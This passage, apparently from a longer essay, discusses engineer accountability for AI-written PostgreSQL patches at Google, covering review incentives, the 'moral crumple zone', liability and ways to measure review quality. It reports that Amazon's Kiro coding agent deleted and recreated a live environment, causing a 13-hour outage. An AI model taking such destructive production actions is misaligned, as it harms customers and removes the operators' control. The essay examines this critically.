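Reports differ on whether Google rewards AI use in performance reviews. In 2025, employees told Business Insider that they expected it to count. A Google spokesperson denied this but said the company encouraged AI use, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. In early 2026, managers told some non-technical employees that their AI use would affect their reviews later that year, according to four employees who spoke to Business Insider and are cited in People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. The 2026 reports cover staff in areas such as sales and strategy, so they don't show whether AI use affects a database engineer's review.

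Meta's policy is more explicit. In 2025 it asked employees to start recording their "AI-driven impact", and it now grades them on how well they use AI, as eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) describes.

Rewarding engineers for using AI can discourage good judgment. Suppose a model drafts the code that replays the index's log records, and the engineer finds the draft so confusing that she deletes it and writes 60 lines herself. She has followed Krishnamurthy's rule, but a count of AI-written lines would include none of her work that day.

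In 2025 Google told its software engineers to use only its own AI tools for writing code, according to The American Bazaar. But The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* cites a report that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. If the restriction still applies to database engineers, and covers reviewing code as well as writing it, they can't use another company's model to look for faults that Google's models tend to miss.

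None of this requires the engineer to use AI for every task. She can have a model write 40 routine test cases, write the log-replay code by hand, and still use AI heavily. The argument for the rule still holds if Google generally expects her to use AI, as long as she can choose which tasks to use it for and her choice doesn't harm her career.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

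One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them by staying full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging, and the operators hadn't designed the control room.

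Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash, and press coverage soon focused on the driver.

An engineer with a PostgreSQL patch is in a much better position than the operators at Three Mile Island or the pilots of Air France Flight 447, because she can decline to submit it. She can also read the code and run tests, while the operators couldn't see the reading they needed. And she has far more time than the pilots had. When ice blocked their plane's speed sensors in 2009, the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and the plane hit the ocean four minutes and 20 seconds later. A patch for PostgreSQL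 core can wait a year, and usually nobody is harmed if she never submits it.

This answers Elish's worry well for any one patch, but less convincingly for a whole year's work. Suppose agents prepare eight patches a week for the engineer, and she has time to check two properly. She can decline the other six. But if a colleague submits all eight and gets the promotion, the next engineer will see that following the rule put her at a disadvantage.

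According to MIT Technology Review, Elish proposes that regulators ask whether the role given to a self-driving car's safety driver is reasonable. Google can ask the same about its engineers. In this example, an engineer can reasonably be held accountable for two patches a week but not for eight.

Unattended agents make the problem harder. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said that Google's engineers were "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". An engineer who comes in on Monday to a patch that agents wrote over the weekend has made few of its design decisions, so she has more to learn before she can defend it. She can still refuse to send it, but if an agent can change a live system by itself, it may do damage before she sees the change.

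### What Amazon did after its outages

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, affected a tool that customers use to track their spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarized by GeekWire. Engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", because someone had set access permissions incorrectly. It said that only one service in one region was affected, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

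Even if Amazon is right about the permissions, one person's mistake should not be enough to let an agent delete a live system. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to its production systems, so it evidently thought that relying on users to be careful was not enough.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors and described safeguards as "not yet fully established". Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

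Amazon publicly denied introducing such a requirement. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. This account is fairer than blaming the engineer alone, and it points to a problem that Amazon can fix.

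Requiring senior engineers at Google to sign off on AI-written code could help catch mistakes, since a junior engineer may not know which ones to look for. But if five engineers each write code that takes two hours to review every day, their senior colleague needs ten hours a day to read it all. She would soon have to approve code she hadn't read, and could then be blamed for its mistakes.

Roytburg describes a different idea from the same internal discussions at Amazon, reported by CNBC: adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. This would suit database work better because the extra scrutiny would depend on how much harm a mistake could do rather than on the engineer's job title. Google could require a second reader for any patch that changes how PostgreSQL stores data or recovers from a crash, even one by its most senior engineer, but not for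 a patch that only makes an error message clearer.

### Accountability and legal liability

An engineer can be accountable at work without owing money to anyone her code harms. In the United States and many other countries, the law generally makes employers liable for harm that employees negligently cause while doing their jobs. A Cloud SQL customer who lost data would normally seek compensation from Google, and the contract would probably limit the amount. Someone who downloaded PostgreSQL for free would have a much weaker claim against anyone, because the license disclaims all warranties.

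Google would bear some of the cost if a faulty core patch harmed its own customers, but probably very little if it harmed Amazon's customers or people who run PostgreSQL themselves. Fear of lawsuits is therefore too weak a reason for Google to pay for careful checking of core patches. Another reason to check them carefully is to keep its standing with the committers, who can delay its next patch.

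Employers don't always bear the legal consequences. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal wrongdoing after the fatal Arizona crash, while the safety driver faced possible charges more than two years later. A database bug is very unlikely to lead to a criminal case, but Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Google could prevent such confusion by stating in writing that accountable engineers won't have to pay for honest mistakes.

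### What Google can provide

The engineer needs time to check her code, and her manager has to count that time as work. If she has ten hours a week for reading AI-written code and a large patch takes four, her manager should expect at most two such patches a week. When a model gets faster, her manager should expect more patches only if she can also check them faster.

A second reviewer inside Google should read each risky patch before it goes to pgsql-hackers. Obvious faults would then take up a colleague's time instead of a volunteer's. The engineer should remain accountable for the patch, because otherwise the engineer and the reviewer might each rely on the other to read it properly.

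Google should also credit engineers for rejecting bad code. An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea to workers who keep correcting an automated system while the system gets the credit. Pichai's 75% figure similarly leaves out engineers' corrections. If an engineer rejects three dangerous drafts and approves the fourth, the fourth counts as AI-generated code, but her three good decisions aren't recorded anywhere. Her performance review could include one example of a draft she rejected and her reasons.

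Finally, somebody has to maintain the code after the accountable engineer leaves. Google could name a second engineer for each feature when the committer accepts it, and give that person a few hours each release cycle to keep up with the code. This would be safer than arranging a handover in the first engineer's last two weeks. The second engineer could also answer for the code when the first is ill or on vacation.

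Google has described some of this publicly, but mostly in general terms:

| What the engineer needs | What Google has said |
|---|---|
| Time to check | Boonstra describes reviewing as a bottleneck, but Google doesn't seem to have published how much time engineers get for it |
| A second reviewer | Google has published general guides to code review, and its March post mentions a PostgreSQL fix with both an author and a reviewer from Google |
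| Credit for rejecting bad code | Google doesn't seem to have described any |
| Maintenance after she leaves | Google names its current PostgreSQL contributors, but doesn't seem to have published a plan for replacing them |

Google may well do more than this internally. An engineer considering a job there could reasonably ask about all four.

### How to tell whether the rule works

The share of AI-written code and the speed of a migration show how much Google produces with AI, but not whether engineers understand and look after the code.

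Google could measure checking directly by planting known faults in AI-written drafts and counting how many the engineers find. If it plants *p* faults and they find *f* of them, along with *g* genuine faults, the estimated number of genuine faults is

*g* × *p* / *f*.

If Google plants 20 faults and engineers find 15 of them, plus 30 genuine ones, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 genuine faults. The engineers therefore probably missed about ten. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as genuine ones, but planted faults may well be easier. Google would also have to tell the engineers about the test in general terms, and remove every planted fault before any code left the test.

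The same test could show whether the engineer "could have checked". Google could have one group review the drafts under its normal workload and give another group twice as long to read them. If the first group found 60% of the planted faults and the second found 90%, the workload would be causing many of the misses. Blaming individual engineers for those would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone. If extra time made no difference, Google would need better tests or training instead.

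Other useful measures would take longer to collect:

- the share of AI-written drafts that engineers reject, since a share near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading
- serious bugs found within two years of a commit, compared with human-written patches of similar size and risk
- the time between a bug report and a useful reply from the accountable engineer
- the number of features whose accountable engineer has left without a successor
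- the hours Google's engineers spend reviewing other people's PostgreSQL patches, compared with the hours they ask of others

Google should be careful about attaching rewards to these numbers. If a revert counts against an engineer, she has a reason to defend a feature she ought to withdraw. A prompt offer to revert, like Gustafsson's for online checksums, should count in an engineer's favor. A target for rejected drafts would be just as bad as a penalty for reverts, because an engineer could meet it by asking a model for poor code and rejecting it.

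Google doesn't seem to have published any of these measurements for its PostgreSQL work. Outsiders can collect some of them from the public commit log and pgsql-hackers archive. With enough time, they could find out how quickly Google's engineers answer reports about their patches, and whether anyone still answers after the original author has left.
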